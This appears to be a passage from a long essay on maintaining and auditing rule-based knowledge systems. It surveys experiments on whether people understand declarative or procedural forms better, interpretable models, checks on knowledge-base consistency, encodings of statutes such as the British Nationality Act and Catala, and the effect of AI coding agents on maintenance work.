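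In 1987 the group had not yet built the tool. The method is designed to show what a change might affect with any possible data, so some of its warnings will be false alarms. It is also designed to list only direct effects, although a maintainer could follow the arrows further to find indirect ones.

Jacob and Froscher (1990), in *A software engineering methodology for rule-based systems*, proposed limiting interactions between rules by dividing them into groups. An algorithm forms the groups, and maintainers concentrate on the facts that carry information between them. "Belongs to a qualifying group" would be such a fact if the rules about passes and alarms were in separate groups. Maintainers would need to document its meaning carefully, but they could more freely change a fact used within only one group.

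Grouping rules could greatly reduce the number of pairs a maintainer has to consider. If XCON's 6,200 rules fell into 62 groups of 100, the groups would contain about 307,000 pairs, or 1.6% of the original 19.2 million. This works only if few facts pass between groups. Jacob and Froscher studied how rules and facts were connected in rule-based systems and found the structure their method needs. They also reported experimental results that supported the method.

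Lindenmayer and colleagues had doubts about an earlier version of this idea. They thought any measure of how closely two rules are related was rather arbitrary, and pointed out that rules within a group can still interact in subtle ways. A rule base also may not divide into a small number of groups.

### Adding exceptions in context

Ripple-down rules, a method that Paul Compton and others developed, limit the effect of a new rule by attaching it to the rule it corrects. When the system gets a case wrong, an expert adds an exception under the rule that gave the wrong answer, and the system stores the case with it. The free-travel policy might grow like this:

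```
If a person is 66 or over, grant.            (stored case: Nora)
    Except if the person lives abroad, refuse.
                               (stored case: a pensioner in Spain)
Otherwise, if a person is registered disabled, grant.
                               (stored case: a man of 40 in Dublin)
```

The system checks the exception only when the rule above it has applied, so the exception cannot change the answer for the man in Dublin. The expert must also choose a condition that is true of the new case and false of the stored one. "Lives abroad" is true of the pensioner in Spain but not of Nora, so Nora keeps her pass. The expert can make the change safely without understanding the rest of the knowledge base, which is close to what McCarthy wanted.

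This safety requires repetition. When a disabled man of 50 who lives in France receives a pass by mistake, somebody has to add the same exception again under the last rule. The system contains no general rule that nobody living abroad travels free, so an auditor who wanted to confirm this would have to check every branch. The protection also covers only stored cases, so a new exception may wrongly change the answer for someone whose case isn't stored but who falls under the rule above it.

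According to *Knowledge maintenance* (Menzies, 1999), Compton found that a finished knowledge base is an unrealistic goal and described an expert system that always needed one more important addition. Menzies argues that this can happen even when the subject does not change, and that builders should therefore pay more attention to maintaining knowledge than to acquiring it. To assess the research, Menzies divided the field into 35 areas by combining seven kinds of knowledge with five things people do with them, such as finding faults and fixing them. The literature offered nothing in over a third of these areas.

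Menzies also criticised an assumption behind many tools, that errors become obvious once people write knowledge in a sufficiently high-level form. One of the survey's examples is a program that tested theories about how nerves and glands interact by looking for a consistent set of assumptions that would explain as many of the observations as possible. In a simplified example, two economists disagree about whether foreign sales raise or lower a company's profits. The theory explains all three observations if profits rose but only two if they fell, so the program would assume that they rose. When researchers applied the program to theories in refereed journals, it found errors that nobody had noticed, using the data that the articles had presented as support. Experts had written these theories as explicit statements and other experts had reviewed them, so being able to read a statement doesn't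 ensure that people will find what's wrong with it.

### When AI agents rewrite the program

Much of the maintenance argument assumes that changing a program takes a lot of work, which is becoming less true. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), Jarred Sumner reports that AI agents supervised by one engineer moved Bun, a system for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. The old program had about 535,000 lines of code, or nearly 49,000 for each day of the project, far more than one person could read carefully in a day.

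AI agents can now interpret conventional code intelligently, which weakens one of Ricks and Abbott's arguments for rules. They thought an editing tool for such code would be very hard to build because it would need to interpret a whole programming language in this way. If thirty programs each contain their own copy of the free-travel age, an agent can look for all thirty copies and change them, so keeping the number in one place saves much less work than it used to.

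Easier rewriting should also help people who maintain rules. McDermott's team took four person-months to reorganise 750 rules, and an agent could presumably do that kind of job much faster and more often. An agent could also write the tool that Lindenmayer and colleagues had designed but not built. Ease of editing is therefore becoming a weaker reason to prefer either declarative rules or procedural code.

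Some of the work of maintaining XCON, however, had little to do with editing. Experts often remembered a special case only when they saw the program get it wrong, and an agent can't find knowledge that nobody has put in the code. MYCIN's tetracycline rule, for example, doesn't include the reason for its age limit, so an agent rewriting the rule in another language couldn't find the reason there.

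Moving a program to a new language is also easier to check than changing what it does. The new program should give the same results as the old one, so a developer can run both on the same inputs and compare them. When a government extends free travel to people who are unfit to drive, some results are supposed to change. An agent could add rule 5 and list every resulting difference in treatment, including those involving Sean and the offer of an alarm, but somebody who knows what the scheme is for must still decide which differences are mistakes.

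Rules may make that review easier. A reviewer of rule 5 reads one new statement and follows two arrows, whereas an agent that rewrites a whole routine may leave hundreds of changed lines to review. But the advantage depends on people understanding rules better than they understand code, which neither XCON's record nor NASA's comparison tested.

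## Do people understand declarative forms better?

Experiments on readers are better evidence than the impressions of the people who built MYCIN or XCON. Researchers express the same content in two forms, give each form to a similar group of people, and record how accurately and quickly they answer questions about it. They have done this with database queries, descriptions of business processes, and models learned from data. Most participants were students or people recruited online, and most of the materials were short, so the results apply more directly to the free-travel rules than to XCON's 6,200 rules.

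### Writing database queries

A query language lets people ask for data stored in tables. The most common one, SQL, is declarative: the user describes the result, and the database system works out how to find it. To list people who qualify for free travel by age, a user could write:

```
SELECT name FROM people
WHERE age >= 66 AND lives_abroad = 'no'
```

In a more procedural language, the user would write the steps: take the table of people, keep the rows with an age of 66 or over, drop those who live abroad, and keep only the names.

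Welty and Stemple (1981), in *Human Factors Comparison of a Procedural and a Nonprocedural Query Language*, ran two experiments in which people wrote queries in SQL or in TABLET, a more procedural language. They made the languages as similar as they could in other respects, using the same kind of tables and keeping the parts unrelated to procedure identical. According to a survey by Jarke and Vassiliou (1982), *Choosing a Database Query Language*, programmers did better than non-programmers, and TABLET was better than SQL for hard queries.

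This evidence favours procedures, but only for writing, and mostly for beginners. Jarke and Vassiliou note that virtually all laboratory experiments on query languages tested how well people learned and remembered a language, so the results apply mainly to occasional users. They also warn that many of the experiments they surveyed were not properly controlled. Their survey also reports that novices had difficulty with statements about *all* the members of a group, which are common in formal rules.

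A more recent experiment suggests why steps might help. SQL lets users name an intermediate result with the keyword WITH, but the whole query is still a single expression. Davulcu, Hanenberg and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Possible Positive Effect of Imperative Constructs in Declarative Languages*, gave students a notation in which each intermediate result looks like a step in an ordinary program, with a name, an equals sign and a semicolon at the end. Swapping a few symbols would turn this notation back into standard SQL, so it added nothing to what SQL could express. Each of 24 students who had passed a database course wrote one long query in each notation. They needed 52% as much time with the step-like notation as with standard SQL.

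The queries were equally declarative in both notations, so the students gained from working in named steps, which a declarative language can also offer, and not from specifying the order of execution. But the experimenters chose a task that suited the new notation, because its description already divided the query into named parts, and they did not expect the same benefit in every situation.

They also expected a smaller effect on reading than on writing. Other experiments that Davulcu and colleagues summarise show that the two can differ. In one, 58 people wrote C++ code that went through a collection of items, and took longer with lambda expressions, a construct borrowed from declarative languages, than with traditional iterators. In another, 20 people worked out the result of Java code faster when it used streams, which are also more declarative, than when it used loops. A result about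 writing therefore can't simply be carried over to reading, but the experiments used different languages and constructs, so they don't prove that declarative code is harder to write and easier to read.

Reading queries matters more now that AI systems write a growing share of them and people check them. Gatterbauer (2026), in *An Extended Tutorial and Vocabulary for Relational Language Design*, calls for systematic research on how notation affects this work. One of the tutorial's examples computes each employee's total sales in SQL and in Soufflé, another declarative language. The two queries have the same structure, but for an employee with no sales, SQL returns a blank value called NULL and Soufflé returns 0. A reader can't tell which to expect from the text of either query alone and, as with the free-travel rules, also has to know something about the engine.

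### Questions about sequence and questions about conditions

Psychologists have suggested that each form suits a different kind of question and that neither is better in general. In 1984, Gilmore and Green studied how people understood and remembered very small programs. Their work supported the idea that procedural programs make it easy to see what happens before or after a given step, while declarative programs make it easy to see which conditions lead to a given result. The explanation is that a notation works well when readers can take the answer straight from it, without first rearranging the information in their heads.

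Fahland, Luebke and colleagues (2009), in *Declarative versus Imperative Process Modeling Languages*, extended this hypothesis to diagrams of business processes. A question about sequence might be "What can the office do directly after checking where an applicant lives?", while a question about conditions might be "What must already have happened if the office has issued a pass?" The paper was theoretical, and they wrote it because supporters of each kind of diagram were making strong claims with little evidence.

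Pichler, Weber and colleagues (2012), in *Imperative versus Declarative Process Modeling Languages*, put the hypothesis to the test. They used two notations. BPMN is procedural and shows the permitted paths through a process, much like a flowchart. ConDec is declarative and permits everything that its constraints do not rule out. A ConDec diagram for a free-travel office might contain three activities and two constraints:

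```
Activities:  check residence, issue pass, record application.
Constraint:  the office must record the application at least once.
Constraint:  the office must check residence before it issues a pass.
```

The office may record the application before or after checking residence. It may also issue five passes to the same person, because no constraint forbids it. A flowchart would allow this only if someone had added a loop.

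The experimenters made four pairs of diagrams, with the same meaning in both notations, and labelled the activities with random letters so that nobody could use knowledge of the subject. Each student saw two processes in BPMN and the other two in ConDec. For each diagram, students answered four questions about sequence and four about conditions. The results for the 27 students with complete data were:

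| | Procedural (BPMN) | Declarative (ConDec) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence: correct answers out of 4 | 3.26 | 2.61 |
| Conditions: correct answers out of 4 | 2.87 | 2.44 |
| Sequence: minutes taken | 1.91 | 2.21 |
| Conditions: minutes taken | 2.06 | 2.79 |

Students answered both kinds of question more accurately and faster with the procedural diagrams, and the overall differences were statistically significant (p = 0.001 for accuracy and 0.002 for speed). If the hypothesis is right, the declarative diagrams should do better on questions about conditions, or at least trail by less than on the other questions. They trailed by less in accuracy (0.43 of an answer, against 0.65 on the other questions) but by more in time (0.73 of a minute, against 0.30). Neither of these differences between question types was statistically significant, so the experiment gives the hypothesis little support.

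However, the students knew procedural diagrams fairly well and had little experience of declarative ones. Pichler and colleagues found signs that the students were still learning the declarative notation during the experiment, and recommended repeating it with people trained equally in both. The random letters made the comparison fairer but may also have affected the result. Advocates of declarative form expect readers to judge whether each statement is true, which nobody can do for "R must come before L".

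Readers of declarative diagrams usually cope well with one constraint at a time but have much more trouble with several together, and more practice may not remove this difficulty. Suppose the office adds a constraint requiring it to record the application before it checks residence. It now cannot issue a pass without having recorded the application, although no single constraint connects those two activities. A flowchart would show all three activities in a line. Symbols that look alike in the two notations can also cause mistakes, since an arrow that means "do this next" in a flowchart may mean only "not before" in a declarative diagram.

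### Tables, trees and rules

The free-travel policy could also be written as a table of cases or as a decision tree, which tests one condition at a time and branches on the result. A decision tree resembles the nested routine, although people often group it with rules as a readable form.

*An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared how accurately, quickly and confidently 51 business students solved problems using these forms. The students did best on all three measures with decision tables, which most of them also found the easiest to use. Larger models led to more mistakes, slower answers and less confidence.

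A table combines the conditions in advance, so a reader only has to find the right row to see what a system will do in a given case. But each further yes-or-no fact can double the number of rows, unless the author can merge some of them. A table also doesn't show the reasons behind its rows. If the age threshold rises to 67, a clerk can change one rule, but could have to check many rows in a table that lists ages separately.

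Rules become harder to read when they introduce new concepts, as well as when they get longer. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied three kinds of complexity in sets of if-then rules: the amount of text, the number of new concepts the rules defined and used, and how often the same condition appeared. Participants recruited online worked out what the rules recommended, checked a recommendation, or said whether a change in the facts would alter it. New concepts slowed them most, followed by length, while repeated conditions had little effect.

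"Belongs to a qualifying group" is a concept of this kind. It saves maintainers from repeating the residence condition for each group, but readers have to remember what it means while working through the rules. A reader who only has to apply a rule may find a repeated condition easier than a new term. So even in a purely declarative system, making the rules easier to maintain can make them harder to understand.

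### Readable models for important decisions

In the late 2010s the question became more urgent because courts, hospitals and lenders were using machine-learning models. Many were trade secrets or too complicated for anyone to follow. Developers often offered a second, simpler model to explain the first.

Cynthia Rudin (2019) argued against this practice in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. A simple explanation cannot match a complicated model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. It must therefore be wrong about some people, and those people cannot tell who they are. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models are less accurate. For data with meaningful categories, such as a person's age and criminal record, she said that simple models often do about as well as complicated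 ones. One of her examples predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

```
If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest.
Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23
           and has 2 or 3 prior offences, predict arrest.
Otherwise, if the person has more than 3 prior offences,
           predict arrest.
Otherwise, predict no arrest.
```

This list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial system that American courts used and that could draw on more than a hundred pieces of information. With a list this short, a defendant can check whether the court has the right number of offences. The order of the first three rules makes no difference because they have the same conclusion, although the word "otherwise" makes the list look procedural.

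The list contains no reasons for its numbers. Clancey could ask a doctor why tetracycline was unsuitable for children under 8. Here, a computer selected 23 rather than 24 because it fitted the records, not because of a theory about crime, so the only justification available is statistical.

Zachary Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, doubted that any class of models is inherently understandable. One of his tests for transparency is whether a person could work through every calculation from the inputs in a reasonable time. A person could do this with four rules but not with thousands, and might find a small neural network easier to work through than a very deep decision tree. Rudin could accept this, since she was recommending models deliberately kept small. Lipton's argument counts against calling a system transparent merely because it consists of rules.

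Both arguments depend on the assumption that people use a model better when they can follow it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption in a series of experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. They were given a version with either two features or eight, and saw either the calculation or only the predicted price. The two versions made practically the same predictions, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from what they had seen.

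People who saw a two-feature model's calculation were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow that output more closely when doing so would have helped them. When the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, people who could see the calculation were less likely to correct it. The experimenters attributed this to information overload.

This result supports Rudin on predicting a model's behaviour, but it counts against a common reason for wanting readable models, that people will notice mistakes. However, the participants were not estate agents, and they were judging one apartment after another, not looking for faults in the model. An auditor with a week and a list of unusual cases would have a better chance of finding faults. The model was also a formula, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done with rules.

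### Rules that teach

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, had proposed a stricter test in 1988. He distinguished three grades of machine learning, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts. A weak learner gets better at its task by learning from data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, as Rudin's list does. An ultra-strong learner can also teach people what it has learned, so that they do the task better than if they had studied the same data themselves. A system passes this last test only if people can use its rules correctly, and saying that the rules look clear isn't enough.

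Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) gave the first such demonstration in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They used inductive logic programming, in which a computer searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. Participants could not work out a concept about relationships from the examples alone, but they could apply the definition the computer found. In a separate experiment, people's understanding depended on how complex the rules were and on whether they contained terms without meaningful names. Such terms can appear when the computer generates a new concept, such as "belongs to a qualifying group", which it may label something like p1.

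Later experiments showed that correct rules can also do harm. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, first tried to teach people noughts and crosses with rules that a computer had learned. Trials with British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and people recruited online showed no consistent effect, partly because most adults already knew the game. The researchers then disguised it as the Island Game, in which players win by taking all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. A player has a *pair* after taking two of the three territories needed to win, if the third is still free. In plain English, the computer's rules were:

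```
To win in one move:    make a move that completes a set of three.
To win in two moves:   make a move that gives you two pairs
                       and leaves your opponent with none.
To win in three moves: make a move that gives you exactly one pair,
                       so that after your opponent's reply
                       you have no pair but can win in two moves.
```

The second rule works because the opponent can block only one of the two pairs. Half the participants saw explanations in words and pictures based on these rules, while the other half saw the same kind of positions and the correct moves. The main comparison used 58 people who had middling scores beforehand, 29 in each group.

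The explanations made no difference in positions that a player could win in one move, and they helped in positions that took two (p = 0.028). In positions that took three, people who had seen the explanations did worse (p = 0.005), although the rule was correct.

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". A rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and takes less mental effort to apply than solving the problem without it. The first rule saves no effort, since anyone can look for a winning move. The second saves effort because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply. The third has seven parts when written out in full, and people who learned only some of them did worse than if they had worked it out for themselves. The researchers put the limit at two parts for people recruited online and four for students. They estimated these limits from what participants wrote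 in the same experiment, so the finding that seven parts were too many is not an independent test of them.

Participants who saw a clear rule on the screen usually could not state it in writing. Fifteen people who had seen the explanations gave 37 accounts of moves in the two-move positions, and only two of these accounts described the strategy clearly and completely. Nobody in any group did so for the three-move positions. However, the researchers had mainly chosen moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over, which made them harder to explain.

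One remedy is to teach complicated rules in smaller pieces. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes a trial of how the order in which concepts were taught affected people's learning of an efficient sorting method. Another remedy is to improve the wording. In the earlier experiments, experts wrote the templates that turned rules into English, and each new subject needed new templates. Large language models could in principle turn rules into English for any subject.

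Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested that idea with a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. The strategy is to choose the test that divides the possible faults most evenly. If p is the share of possible faults in the smaller group, and all are equally likely, the information a test is expected to provide is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

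If eight faults are equally likely, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, and three tests that each halve the remaining faults will find the right one. A test that splits them one and seven gives about 0.54 bits. A computer learned rules for choosing good tests, and language models turned the rules into explanations. Experts checked the explanations and rejected some that contained serious errors.

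Of the 144 people whose results were analysed, 40 learned without explanations, 62 with explanations written by the language models, and 42 with short ones written by experts. Everyone then solved problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list, which all reward the same strategy. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these problems.

The researchers looked separately at the 56 people who had done well at the start. On circuits, those given the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher than those given none, while the language models' explanations made no difference. Ai and colleagues call the result exploratory, because they had not planned it as the main comparison, and dividing people into smaller groups makes chance findings more likely.

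Before the trial, three language models graded the explanations, and two of them had also written some of the explanations. The graders preferred the longer explanations by language models to the experts' templates from earlier studies. Their criteria included depth and level of detail, which did not help people learn. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and current ones might well write better explanations. The grades would still have to be checked against what people learn, because the two did not match here.

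These experiments all compared rules with no rules, or one explanation with another. None gave people the same learned strategy written as procedural code, so they show when readable rules help, but not that the declarative form is the reason.

### Which task, which reader and how many rules

The best form for someone inspecting the free-travel system would depend on the job. A clerk who wants to know what happens next to an application would probably do better with a flowchart, and one deciding a single case would do better with a table. A programmer writing a long query may want named steps, even in a declarative language. The evidence for reviewers looking for mistakes is thinner and less encouraging. The apartment experiment suggests giving them a list of unusual cases to try, as well as a clear statement of how the system works.

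The reader's background also matters. Programmers did better than non-programmers in the query experiments, and students did better with the kind of diagram they already knew. Auditors who have spent years reading flowcharts probably won't find a set of constraints clearer at first. With equal training in both, the difference might shrink or reverse.

The experiments differ most from real systems in size. The limit of two to four parts applied to rules that people had to learn quickly and then use from memory. A maintainer can look rules up on the screen, so could presumably handle more. But the main trouble with XCON was that a new rule could change the effect of another rule that the maintainer had no reason to read. These experiments didn't test for that problem, because they showed people everything that mattered.

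A direct test would use a policy with several hundred rules, written both as a knowledge base and as well-organised code. Reviewers equally trained in both would each review a proposed change like the one that let people who are unfit to drive travel free. The experimenters would count how many reviewers noticed that Sean, who is 25, would be offered a home alarm.

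## What an auditor can check in a formal knowledge base

Readers can miss mistakes even in clearly written rules, but if the rules are in a formal language, a computer can search them for some kinds of mistake. Plant and Gamble, in *Methodologies for the development of knowledge-based systems, 1982–2002*, distinguish verification, which is checking that a system is being built right, from validation, which is checking that it is the right system to build. A computer can do much of the verification from the rules alone, but validation also needs something to compare the rules with, such as a law.

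### Four checks on five rules

Suppose the free-travel office has changed its rules to these:

```
Rule A. If a person is 66 or over,
        that person belongs to a qualifying group.
Rule B. If a person belongs to a qualifying group
        and does not live abroad, that person travels free.
Rule C. If a person lives abroad,
        that person does not travel free.
Rule D. If a person is a war veteran, that person travels free.
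Rule E. If a person is 66 or over and lives alone,
        that person belongs to a qualifying group.
```

A program can look for contradictions by working backwards from opposite conclusions. Rules B and D grant free travel, and rule C denies it. Rules B and C never apply to the same person, because C is for people who live abroad and B is for people who don't. But rules C and D both apply to a war veteran who lives abroad, so the program reports that combination.

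The five rules are consistent by themselves, since they would all be true if no veterans lived abroad. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the reported combination can occur. Veterans do live abroad, so the office must change a rule. In *Two Aspects of the Validation and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, Bench-Capon, Coenen and colleagues describe a tool that works this way, from a project on compensation claims against British Coal. The tool lists facts that would produce a contradiction if they were all true, and a person then considers whether they could all be true.

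If the office withdraws rule D, an auditor may want to prove that nobody on record as living abroad can travel free. To do so, the auditor needs to describe one situation in which the remaining rules are all true and a person living abroad does not travel free. In this situation, the person is also in a qualifying group. Rules A and E are true because their conclusion is true. Rule B is true because it covers only people who do not live abroad, and rule C is true because the person does not travel free.

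None of this depends on the person's age, household or war record, so one argument covers all eight kinds of applicant who live abroad, and would still cover them if the office recorded forty more facts about each person. But the proof is only about what the files contain, so a man who moves to Spain without telling the office can still travel free.

A redundancy check flags rule E because rule A already covers everyone rule E applies to. The redundancy is harmless until the office raises the age in rule A to 67 and forgets to change rule E. People of 66 who live alone would then keep their passes, while those who live with someone would lose them. The British Coal tools could find rules like E, as well as rules whose conditions can't be traced back to anything a user can enter.

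An auditor can check for gaps by looking for applicants whom no rule covers, such as a 40-year-old in Dublin who has never been a soldier. An engine that answers no whenever it can't derive yes would refuse this person a pass. That is presumably what the office wants, but the engine would also refuse an applicant if somebody had accidentally deleted the rule that entitled them to one.

### Why expressive languages are harder to check

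These checks are easy with five rules, but the time they take can rise steeply as rules are added. In propositional logic, which joins whole statements with words such as "and", "or" and "not", a set of statements is consistent if some assignment of true and false to the basic statements makes every statement in the set true. With n basic statements, there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. Deciding whether a set is consistent is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed assignment, but nobody knows a method that always quickly finds one that works when one exists, and most computer scientists believe there is no such method.

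A knowledge base Δ entails a conclusion φ exactly when Δ and "not φ" are inconsistent, so proving that φ follows means ruling out every assignment that makes Δ true and φ false. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, point out that even for this very restricted logic, there seems to be no reliably fast method.

Full first-order logic adds "every" and "some", along with relations between things, so it can express a rule about everyone with a parent who was a citizen. Checking whether a set of such sentences contains a contradiction is undecidable, meaning that no program can always stop with the right answer for every set. A suitable program will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may search forever if there isn't, so an auditor still waiting for a result cannot tell whether the sentences are consistent.

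Levesque and Brachman note that the same problem would arise in English, or in any language that can express as much as first-order logic. They argue that the expressive power of logic matters mostly because of what it lets people leave unsaid. A file might record that either Nora or her sister has turned 66, without recording which. To work out what follows, a program has to consider both possibilities, and several such statements multiply the cases. An ordinary database cannot hold a statement like that, so a program can answer questions from it mostly by looking things up and counting.

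In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, Brachman and Levesque (1984) found that the computation needed for one kind of inference is "perilously sensitive to small changes in the representation language". For this reason, the language behind AT&T's PROSE left out general forms of "or" and "not".

These results describe the worst case, and many large sets of rules are much easier to check. An auditor who checks rules before an office adopts them can also usually wait overnight for an answer. Levesque and Brachman illustrate how much the acceptable wait varies by contrasting a mathematician, who may be happy to let a theorem prover run for months on an open problem, with a robot that needs to know whether it is raining before it can act.

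### A nationality law as a logic program

Statutes are a good test of these ideas because they already consist largely of rules, and because the programmers have no authority over what the rules mean. In the summer of 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules. It took two months, and no legal expert helped. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, estimate that the complete Act needs about 500 rules. In simplified wording, the first is:

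```
A person becomes a citizen at birth
   if the birth is in the United Kingdom,
   and the Act is already in force,
   and a parent is a citizen or settled in the country.
```

The program answered questions about particular people and could explain its answers as MYCIN did. Where the Act used a vague phrase such as "good character", the program could give a conditional answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

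The Act's rule on abandoned babies caused another problem. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. The obvious translation makes the baby a citizen if the engine cannot show that the baby was *not* born to a qualifying parent. But if the engine treats both negatives as a failure to find proof, it finds no qualifying parent, because the parents are unknown, and concludes that the baby was not born to one. It then denies citizenship, which is the opposite of the Act's intended result.

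A check for contradictions would not have caught this mistake, because the faulty rule is consistent. The team found it by comparing the rule's effect with the purpose of the Act. They fixed it by letting the engine conclude that a baby had no qualifying parent only after identifying both parents and finding that neither qualified.

Writing the rules also exposed a gap in the law. If the parents of an abandoned baby come forward years later and neither qualifies, the original reason for the child's citizenship is gone, but Sergot and colleagues found nothing in the Act about what should happen next. Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act saw the program in January 1984 and remarked that such a program could also help people draft rules.

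The team had mixed results when they changed the rules. They first treated "parent" as a relation between two people. Then they reached a section under which children become legitimate when their parents marry, so a man could become a child's legal father years after the birth. They had to add a date to the relation and revise every rule that used it. They wrote that once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy "was largely a matter of luck" and usually depended on whether they had chosen convenient terms at the start.

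### Choices that the encoder makes

Philip Leith, a legal scholar trained in computer science, attacked the project in 1986 and looked back on the dispute in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010). He objected that lawyers argue over what a law means, whereas a program contains one meaning. He and John Morison had interviewed barristers, who valued knowing how to move a case along more than knowing the rules, and who thought the outcome often depended on the judge. Leith called formalised law "static and conservative", and ridiculed the idea of two lawyers in court, each waving a printout in their own side's favour.

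Stamper, in *The Role of Semantics in Legal Expert Systems and Legal Reasoning*, describes how people dispute an official's application of rules to facts. Someone who dislikes the result first checks the deduction and, if it is correct, questions what the words mean. A knowledge base can help with checking the deduction, but its author has already decided what the words mean.

Suppose a law gives free travel to anyone who "is 66 or over or registered disabled and lives in the country". A 70-year-old living abroad qualifies if the residence condition applies only to disabled people, but not if it applies to everyone. A programmer has to pick one reading, so an auditor who looks only at the finished rules won't see the ambiguity.

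Sergot and colleagues had made such choices too. The Act does not state the date an abandoned baby becomes a citizen, so they used the day somebody finds the baby. They reported this assumption and said it would be easy to change. They had also said they were not trying to reproduce legal reasoning as a whole. Leith's objection therefore means that a proof about an encoded law can establish only what follows from one reading of that law. Such a proof is still useful, because an official needs to know what a chosen reading implies.

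### Keeping each rule next to its source

One way to expose these choices is to tie every rule to the passage it represents. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems*, allow one passage to become several rules but recommend that no rule combine several passages. An expert can then compare each rule directly with its passage. This works only if the rule keeps its meaning when the expert reads it alone, and the expert is confident that the rules for a passage cover all of it.

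Their British Coal application shows why such links also matter for maintenance. Court judgments, regulations, technical instructions, company policy and other developments could require up to about 100 changes a year. One of the project's tools traced a faulty rule back to its source, and another listed everything a change in the source put in doubt.

Sergot objected that if Parliament amends a law so often that its text becomes a mess, a knowledge base that follows the text will be a mess too. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that future amendments will apply to the existing text, however untidy it is, and that the experts who check the rules know that text. They admitted that one encouraging project could not prove the benefits and called for experiments.

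*Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a language in which lawyers and programmers work through a statute together and put the code for each article directly below its text. Catala follows the way statutes state a general rule and then exceptions to it. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error instead of silently using whichever comes first. It also stops if no rule applies. While writing the rules for French family benefits in Catala, the team found a bug in the official implementation.

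### Several people encode one law

Programmers given the same law can write different programs. Lisa Shay and colleagues (2013), in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, gave 52 programmers the speed records of a car on an hour-long commute and asked each to write a program that would issue speeding tickets. Although a speed limit is about as precise as a law can be, some programs issued no tickets, and others issued one for every reading above the limit. The law did not specify whether ten seconds of speeding is one offence or several. Results still varied, though less, in a group that received a specification reviewed by lawyers.

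Even people with legal training can encode the same law differently or incorrectly. In *Converting Copyright Legislation into Machine-Executable Code*, Alice Witt and colleagues (2021) asked people with legal training to encode parts of Australia's copyright law separately. Their rules were more alike when they first agreed on the key terms, but they still interpreted the law differently in places. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Nel Escher and colleagues (2024) watched fifteen teams turn a bankruptcy statute into software. Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice, even though six teams included legal experts, and the participants did not notice the errors.

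Language models have made encoding a law much less work. Georgetown University's Beeck Center (2025), in *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, tested them on the rules for American food and health benefits. The models did better when given the policy documents and a template to fill in, but could not yet produce complete, working code. Current models are much better programmers, but programming skill doesn't determine which of two defensible readings a court will prefer, or whether ten seconds of speeding is one offence.

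Encodings that take little work to produce could still help an auditor. An agency could have several models encode a statute separately, then search for applicants whom the versions treat differently. The resulting list of cases, such as the pensioner in Spain, would show a lawyer where the wording is ambiguous. The list would miss any misreading common to all the models, which is a real risk if they were trained on similar texts.

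### Procedures can be verified too

These checks may depend less on declarative form than on precise meaning. A programmer can also prove that a procedure meets a formal specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do. This requires a programming language with exact rules for what each instruction does.

The specification for the free-travel routine might be that anyone who lives abroad gets the answer no. Line 1 already guarantees this, so the routine meets the specification.

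Proving something about a loop takes another step, because a loop may repeat any number of times. Suppose a program goes through a list of applicants and adds those who qualify to a list of pass holders, which starts empty. To prove that the finished list contains nobody who lives abroad, the programmer shows that this is true of the empty list, and that if it is true before an applicant is considered, it is still true afterwards. It must then be true at the end, however many people applied. A statement that is true before and after every pass through a loop is called a loop invariant.

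The method works for much larger programs. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* a computer-checked proof that the core of an operating system met its specification. The core was about 8,700 lines of C, an ordinary procedural language. Tools for such work are still appearing. Velvet, which verifies procedural programs, was released in October 2025, according to the timeline of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

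Proof requires knowledge with a precise meaning, which declarative form does not guarantee. MYCIN's knowledge was declarative, but nobody could have proved that it would never recommend a dangerous drug to a patient who didn't need it, because no one had defined precisely when a patient needs a drug.

Procedural code is no easier to check than a formal knowledge base. No program can decide for every procedure whether it meets its specification, so programmers must restrict the code, supply invariants by hand or accept that some checks will not finish. Rules without loops or hidden effects are often easier to check, but so is a simple routine like the one for free travel.

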